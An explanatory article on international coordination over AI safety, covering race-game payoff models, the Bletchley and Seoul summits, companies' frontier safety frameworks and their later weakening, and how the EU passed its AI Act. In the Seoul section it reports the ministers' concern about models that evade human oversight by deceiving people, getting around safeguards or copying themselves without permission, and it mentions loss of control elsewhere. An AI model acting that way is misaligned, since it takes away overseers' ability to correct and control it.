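# International coordination on AI safety and the influence of regional blocs

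## The coordination problem and the kinds of agreement and bloc

International coordination on AI safety is the attempt by governments to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence together, through shared principles, summits, joint testing and treaties. These risks include the misuse of AI models to build weapons and a loss of human control over AI systems. Most governments say that such harms would cross borders; 28 countries and the European Union (EU) said so in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Yet by December 2026 no government had accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes as the pioneer of its kind. The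 treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the capability of models or the computing power behind them.

Coordination is difficult partly because governments mean different things by risk. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, worked on the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for digital cooperation. She told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that some developing countries had asked during the talks, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They suspected a new version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan has seen more agreement on safety since then. But agreement about the danger would not be enough, because states that fear the same catastrophe can still have reason to race to build the AI that might cause it.

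### Why states race

This coordination problem is much older than AI. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Building alone would give Britain a defensive advantage, and letting Russia build alone would leave Britain much worse off. If both built, each would spend a lot of money without improving its position. The memorandum recommended building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

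*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, models the AI version of the problem with two countries. Each country chooses either restraint, which means developing AI at a baseline pace, or racing, which means going faster by taking resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. That country receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose an amount c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

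The table uses the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A lone racer's expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c, and its rival's is 4 − c. Each state expects 6 − c if both race and 6 if both show restraint. The table shows the payoffs for a low and a higher shared risk, with State 1's listed first.

| Choices | Shared risk c = 1 | Shared risk c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
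| State 1 races, State 2 restrains | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| State 1 restrains, State 2 races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

With c = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races, so each state races whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. With c = 3 the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Racing against a restrained rival now earns 5, while joint restraint earns 6, so neither state has a reason to break away. But a state that expects the other to race will race too, because racing then earns 3 and holding back earns 1. The game changes from the first kind to the second at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. A smaller prize for coming first, or a smaller head start from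 racing, would lower that threshold.

People disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a US race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it finished, a loss of control would threaten the winner as well, and the few people in command could overturn their own country's government. On those assumptions, the race is a stag hunt. In the forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whether the race becomes a stag hunt depends on the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of it is enough. A commenter objected that a leader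 who hopes to escape ageing and death through the technology might value winning far more highly.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% chance that a racing winner loses control, based on surveys of experts. The paper's formulas imply that two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, will both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other does not. Between those thresholds, the states face a stag hunt. The outcome can be worse when the states are unequal, with the leader pausing out of caution while the laggard races.

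These payoffs are not measurements, and governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ between rivals. If one state puts the shared risk at 1 and the other at 3, the first races whatever the other does, and the second races too because it expects this. This is a strong reason to want a common scientific assessment. Abraham and colleagues likewise expect incentives to favour acceleration until coordination is based on common knowledge of the risks.

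### What verification and penalties change

In the column with c = 1, a penalty of more than 1 on a lone racer brings its payoff below 6, so restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. If the penalty applies to every racer and exceeds 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does. A penalty that is imposed only half the time has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

No world authority can fine a great power, though, so the realistic penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing again. This requires verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement. If the rival detects cheating in time with probability q and then races as well, the cheater's expected payoff is 7 − 2q, which is less than 6 when q is above one half. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes a fuller version with payoffs of 3.2 for an unanswered secret advance, 2.5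 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a joint race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. With those payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

At that level of monitoring, a state that did cheat would still get away with it 68% of the time. The monitoring also uses up more than half of what each side gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat needs less time to overtake. In Gan's example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 months two years in. After 18.9 months, the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires. These dates are only illustrations, because Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival and strategic control, but the trend matters for any long pause.

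Verification does not need to be as reliable in a stag hunt. When the shared risk c is 3, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. When c is 10, that threshold falls to one in five. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on superintelligence could be far from perfect and still work. They also address an old problem in arms control: inspectors thorough enough to confirm compliance may learn military secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that rivals could see them from outside, and that states could keep these separate from military computing. They concede that this argument is weaker if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

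The form of the agreement also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first party to defect would improve its odds of winning, and argues that a well-designed verified agreement would probably leave that party less room to build a large lead.

### Rivalry and safety effort

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats racing as a matter of degree, with each team choosing how much safety to give up for speed. A team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and its safety level s lies between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, the rival's success is as bad for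 the losing team as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is the level of enmity, or full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity (e = 1) each choose s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk, while increasing the number of teams to five at full enmity raises it to 80%.

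Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk in this model. When two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. At half that enmity, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own, but ignorance is still safest. This would weaken the case for inspections and shared tests, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the contest. In its model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, rivals compete less when they discover a wide gap, and this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

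Because n counts developers, a merger of research programmes would lower it. A regional bloc whose members only regulate AI does not change n, so it can reduce the danger only in other ways, such as by lowering enmity or creating a credible penalty. Most countries do not appear in these models. Roussel and colleagues include only two players because so few states have the computing power and talent to compete. The other countries have to work through agreements and groupings.

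### The ladder of instruments

The least binding kind of agreement is the declaration, a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. It can signal a government's intentions to rivals, which helps in a stag hunt, but a government that ignores it loses little more than credibility. Next is the company pledge, in which developers promise, for instance, to test models for dangerous abilities before release. A pledge covers the people who build the systems, but it depends on their goodwill unless a government turns it into law. Then comes technical cooperation, in which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, share methods and results. Nobody has to act on the results, but they can help rivals reach a common view of the danger. The most binding kind is the treaty, a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies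 such as the EU, that binds those that ratify it. A more binding agreement does not always have a larger effect, since a strict treaty without the leading AI powers may restrain their companies less than a pledge the companies keep.

Treaties also take effect in stages, and news that a country has "joined" one often means only that it has signed. Signing signals that the state intends to take part and, under the general law of treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state later accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Its duties begin only when the treaty enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes particular provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose.

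### Four kinds of grouping

The groupings that matter for AI differ in what their members give up. The EU, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union are regional blocs, which are permanent organisations of neighbouring states that take common positions or make common rules. Other groupings need not be regional.

| Kind of grouping | Examples | What members give up |
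|---|---|---|
| Law-making union | EU | Part of their power to legislate |
| Consensus association | ASEAN, African Union | Some freedom to go their own way, mostly by their own consent |
| Leaders' club | G7, BRICS | No legal power; each leader's name goes on a joint text |
| Single-purpose coalition | States that join forces on one issue | Whatever the one agreement asks |

In the EU, a qualified majority of governments, acting with the elected Parliament, can pass a law that applies even in countries whose governments voted against it. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member objects. The African Union also seeks consensus, but its founding treaty allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Both blocs' main AI texts so far are advisory. ASEAN's guide of February 2024 offers principles and risk-assessment templates to governments and firms, and Okolo and Raji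 class the African Union's strategy of July 2024 as non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding regional instrument. The G7, a club of rich democracies, and BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, have no common legislature. Their leaders meet and agree on a text, and each government then decides whether to carry it out. A coalition is narrower still, and its members can choose partners who already agree with them.

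### Four parts of influence

Governments claim influence over AI rules, but the claim is hard to check unless influence is defined. The weakest form is attending the meetings, which a list of participants can confirm. A stronger form is influence over the text, which a country has if wording it proposed, or a change it demanded, survives into the final version. Okolo and Raji stress this distinction on behalf of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which others often invite to the margins of a meeting or ask to sign a finished document. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating and drafting the Council of Europe treaty, but none had signed it by July 2025.

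A country has the power to block when its refusal can stop a text from passing or taking effect. Under a consensus rule, every member has this power. It is limited, since blocking an agreement leaves AI companies as free as they were before. The power to make firms comply is the rarest of the four, and it is visible when companies change a product, hand over information or pay a fine. Having a large market helps a great deal. Firms and governments outside the EU sometimes adopt its rules because they want access to its market or a ready-made template, which is known as the Brussels effect.

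Joining a bloc can increase one kind of influence a state has and reduce another. A small EU state gives up its veto over laws that pass by qualified majority, but gains a say in rules that the world's largest AI companies must follow to sell in Europe. An ASEAN member keeps its veto over the association's AI guide, but the guide is voluntary for companies.

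## 2019 to 2024: shared principles, Bletchley and Seoul

Governments began with broad principles, when few of them treated the most capable models as a separate problem. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI. Under it, governments and the organisations that build or use AI should respect human rights, be open about how their systems work, keep those systems secure and answer for the results. The G20, which includes China and Russia, drew on it for its own principles. In June 2020, 14 countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI, which brought experts together for research and pilot projects but asked nothing of companies.

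UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reached many more countries. Its 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The recommendation asks governments to assess how AI systems affect people's rights and to rule out social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. None of these texts is binding.

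The G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023, led that October to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Organisations that follow it are meant to test their systems for serious risks before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and protect them from theft. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report their progress through a questionnaire covering seven areas, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

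### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first AI Safety Summit to deal with frontier AI in particular. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) sets out the case for it. A few days before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that better chips and more computing power were driving AI forward at unprecedented speed, and that the benefits depended on dealing with the risks. The participants, about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought there was little time to act. Many also thought governments had to look beyond their traditional groupings and work with states whose interests differed from their own, which in practice meant inviting China.

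The United States and China both agreed to the declaration on the first day, 1 November, together with 26 other countries and the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU as a participant, along with six of its members (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). The other 21 members had only the EU to represent them. Three African Union members (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three ASEAN members (Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore) took part, but neither organisation is on the list. A small EU state therefore had an indirect voice at a meeting that most small states elsewhere did not attend.

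The governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They thought this harm could come from intentional misuse or from a failure to keep AI in line with human intent, and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

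It matters that the US and China agreed to the same wording, but signing it required no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of how much either government would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

The declaration encourages developers to be transparent about their plans for managing harmful capabilities, and it leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances. It sets no limit on what anyone may build, defines no unacceptable level of risk, and creates no duty to test models and no body to check on developers. It does not mention military AI. Its only dated commitment was to meet again in 2024.

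A smaller group went somewhat further on the second day. Several governments and the leading developers agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release, and the companies said they would support independent evaluation of their next models. Participants also raised bolder ideas and put them off to later summits:

- putting the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course"
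- presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe
- letting governments test models early in training
- setting limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its operators

The summit's most durable product was probably a series of scientific reports on the state of knowledge about frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the work, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The reports set out the evidence and the disagreements among experts, and make no policy recommendations. They are the closest thing governments have to a common assessment of risk, which would make joint restraint easier. But two governments can still read the same chapter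 on loss of control and reach very different estimates of how likely it is.

### Seoul, May 2024: the governments' texts

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts. They had fewer backers than the Bletchley Declaration, and China, the most important Bletchley backer after the United States, did not back them.

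| Text | Who agreed | EU members listed by name | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Agreed |
| Seoul Declaration and annexed Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | France, Germany, Italy | Absent |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Attended the meeting but did not join |

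China is absent from the leaders' declaration, but according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, may therefore give the wrong impression when it says that China "refrained from signing" the declaration. The ministerial statement is a better guide to Beijing's position, because Chinese officials attended that meeting and China still did not join the list of countries backing it. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, gives no reason for this and looks forward to "continued engagement". Brazil and Ireland, which had both backed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it.

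The leaders' declaration gives safety the same weight as innovation and inclusivity, and the word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the three texts. The ministers, however, were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley, naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance when a model deceives people, gets around safeguards or copies itself without permission. The first does not cover what governments might do with the same model.

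Britain announced that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers wrote, more cautiously, that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. When that summit opened in February 2025, governments still had not agreed on any thresholds.

### The network of AI safety institutes

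The Seoul summit also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which did some work between summits. Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, where the companies present agreed to let it test their frontier models before release. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). In the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the EU said they aimed to connect such institutes, and suggested that members of the network could share information about models, track incidents and design tests together.

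The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is therefore represented twice, through its own seat and the EU's, while the other 26 EU members have to work through the EU's AI Office. These include Germany and Italy, which had signed the Statement of Intent under their own names. Kenya joined without having signed it, and China has no seat.

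Much of the joint work has been about how to test AI models and agents. American, British and Singaporean experts ran a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 in late 2024. A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two openly available models with thousands of prompts in ten languages. Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

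These results are useful for verifying any future agreement, because inspectors from rival states would need tests that produce the same outcome no matter who runs them. But the network has no power to keep a model off the market, and its members have depended largely on companies' cooperation for access.

The word "safety" has since fallen out of favour. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. That June, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as part of a wider change in US policy. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names suggest that members found it easier to agree on measuring AI than on making it safe, though they do not prove that the testing got worse.

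### What the companies promised

Companies made the strongest pledges at Seoul. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Nine were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two each came from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. The Chinese firm, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed even though its government joined none of the summit's agreements. Four more companies had signed by February 2025, when the UK government updated the list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

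The full text is archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it will stay below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish all of this in a safety framework by the French summit.

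In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Bengio singled out the promise to halt for praise. The promise is unusual because a company that kept it would stop even if its rivals carried on, which is the worst outcome for a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether its own models have crossed them. A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

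### What the companies did

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, keeps an index of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In early 2025, around the deadline, the index listed 11 of the 20 signatories, though xAI's document was still a draft. Seven others had published nothing, including Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices. Of the original 16 companies, nine had a finished framework.

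The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded those 16 more strictly and found that ten had missed at least one part of the commitment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, splits the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. METR's count of nine is higher than the Midas Project's count of six fully compliant companies because METR counts documents, while the Midas Project also assesses their contents. Meta, for example, had published a framework but did not meet every component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

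Progress after the deadline was slow. xAI's finished framework (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months late. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the company violated that policy soon afterwards by releasing a coding model. Nvidia also published a framework, bringing the total to twelve by December 2025, when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The count of eight treats IBM and Samsung as having no framework.

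*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the twelve documents oblige companies to do, scoring each on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

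A low score partly reflects a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines built up over decades. But the researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain a good part of the shortfall. The study covers only what companies wrote down, and their conduct could be better or worse.

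An earlier set of pledges had a similar weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on promises to the US government, nearly all made in 2023. The average score was 54%, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The scores are based on public disclosures, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would get no credit. This is as much a problem with the pledges as with the method, because nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance.

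### The retreat from the promise to stop

The promise to halt began to weaken in 2026. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, one of the models for the Seoul commitments, required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave the plainer reason that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and METR's *Published company policies*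 lists version 3.4 as the current one.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Of the seven Seoul signatories it graded, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework two years after the summit. Seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and put Mistral last with an F. European governments had backed every Seoul text, but this evidently did not ensure that Mistral, Europe's leading developer, kept its commitments.

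These grades should be interpreted with some care. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That objection is fair for a general safety grade, but it does not explain the missing framework, which Mistral had promised to publish by February 2025.

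Anthropic and OpenAI had by then endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each of them wanted other well-resourced companies, in both China and the United States, to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. Players in a stag hunt would be expected to behave this way when they do not trust the others to hold back. It also means that little remains of the part of the Seoul commitments that applied regardless of what rivals did, and that the companies are asking for a kind of agreement that governments had not made.

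The framework has survived as a document because lawmakers took it up. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, so it matters a lot whether the law sets minimum contents. The EU goes further on this. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

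## 2021 to 2026: how the European Union made one AI law for 27 states

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, a binding law, in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, only the Commission can propose a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which a minister from each member state votes, then draw up their amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions agree in private on a common text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve.

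The 2021 draft regulated AI by its use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It contained very little about models that can do many different things. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, days before the Council adopted its position, and in June 2023 Parliament called for duties on the developers of the models behind such systems. The Council and Parliament reached a deal that December. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, ministers approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It does not cover military AI or national security, which remain the responsibility of the member states.

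### Duties on the developers of models

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how the model works, give firms that build on it the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

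As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the unit for counting calculations. Developers may train models of any size, but above this threshold they must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold does not pose such risk.

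The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details. Independent experts drafted the Code in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

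The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a company to correct a fault and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases it can also take a model off the EU market, which the international network of AI safety institutes cannot do.

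The office's staff is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget.

### How the Council counts votes

A law passes the Council by qualified majority if at least 15 of the 27 member states vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80% of EU laws pass this way, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. If fewer than four states vote against a law, it passes however many people they represent.

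The table applies these rules to the 2026 population figures in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). It assumes that all other states vote in favour.

| States voting against | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53.0% | Fails |
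| Germany, France, Bulgaria, Malta | 23 | 64.8% | Fails |
| Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal | 20 | 65.2% | Passes |
| The 13 smallest states | 14 | 90.4% | Fails |

Germany, France and Italy together have 46.8% of the EU's population, far more than the roughly 35% needed to block a law. They also need a fourth state, but any state will do, even Malta, which has 0.13% of the population. If none of the three opposes a law, its opponents need at least eight states to reach the population threshold.

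Small states can also block a law if enough of them vote against it. The 13 smallest have less than 10% of the EU's people, but if they all vote against a law, the other 14 states are too few to pass it. This is harder than it looks, since 13 governments from Ireland to Cyprus would have to agree on what to oppose.

### The objection of November 2023

This arithmetic nearly determined what happened to the rules on models. In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. Their joint paper, seen by Euractiv (2023), proposed codes of conduct instead. There would be no sanctions at first, and they could be introduced later only if companies systematically broke the codes and a study had established what went wrong. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves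 on AI regulation*, developers would have to produce model cards, short documents that explain what a model does. A Parliament official described the move to Euractiv as "a declaration of war".

The three governments did not want to hold back Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that they hoped would challenge the American companies. Parliament answered that it made no sense to regulate small firms while exempting the most powerful models. The December deal was a compromise, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The duties were still legally binding, so the three governments had lost on the main point, and France spent January 2024 looking for enough allies to reopen the text or reject it.

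Austria could have been the fourth state in a blocking minority. It had its own complaints about the Act, and its 2% of the population would have been enough for the four to stop it. The news site PYMNTS reported at the time that doubts in four countries put the law at risk. But while France wanted a looser law, Austria wanted a stricter one because it was worried about data protection and about the exceptions that let police use remote biometric identification. The four could still have blocked the Act together, since a vote against counts the same whatever the reason, but they could hardly have agreed on a replacement.

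The three did not hold together long enough to try. Bertuzzi (2024), reporting from Brussels, describes how each of them gave way:

- In Germany, the digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated within the governing coalition and dropped his reservations at the end of January.
- Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and did not want a quarrel during its G7 presidency.
- In France, the economy ministry opposed the text, but the culture ministry wanted its protections for copyright holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police.

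Belgium, which held the Council's rotating presidency, told the member states to take or leave the text as a whole and rejected French attempts to delay the vote. The ambassadors of all 27 states approved it on 2 February 2024.

| What the objectors wanted | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Legal duties, with a code as one way to show compliance |
| No sanctions until companies break the codes systematically | Fines for a first breach, but none before August 2026 |
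| A higher threshold for systemic risk (France) | The threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with a promise to update it |
| More protection for trade secrets (France) | A mention in the preamble, which later rules must take into account |

Accounts differ on how well France did. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France agreed after obtaining the regular update of the threshold and the passage on trade secrets, and quotes the economy ministry as saying "we have been heard". Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) says France backed down on both the threshold and copyright. The second account fits the text better, because the negotiators had fixed the operative articles in December, and a ministry that has lost its main demand has every reason to publicise smaller gains. France did keep some influence over the law's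 implementation, because the Commission still had about 20 pieces of secondary legislation to write.

### What a small member state has

Malta could have decided that vote only by joining three much larger countries. Its everyday influence has other sources, and the table compares that influence with Ireland's and Germany's.

| | Malta | Ireland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of EU population | 0.13% | 1.20% | 18.47% |
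| Votes towards the 15 states required | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seats in Parliament, out of 720 | 6 | 14 | 96 |
| Seats on the AI Board | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn in the Council presidency | 6 months in 13½ years | 6 months in 13½ years | 6 months in 13½ years |

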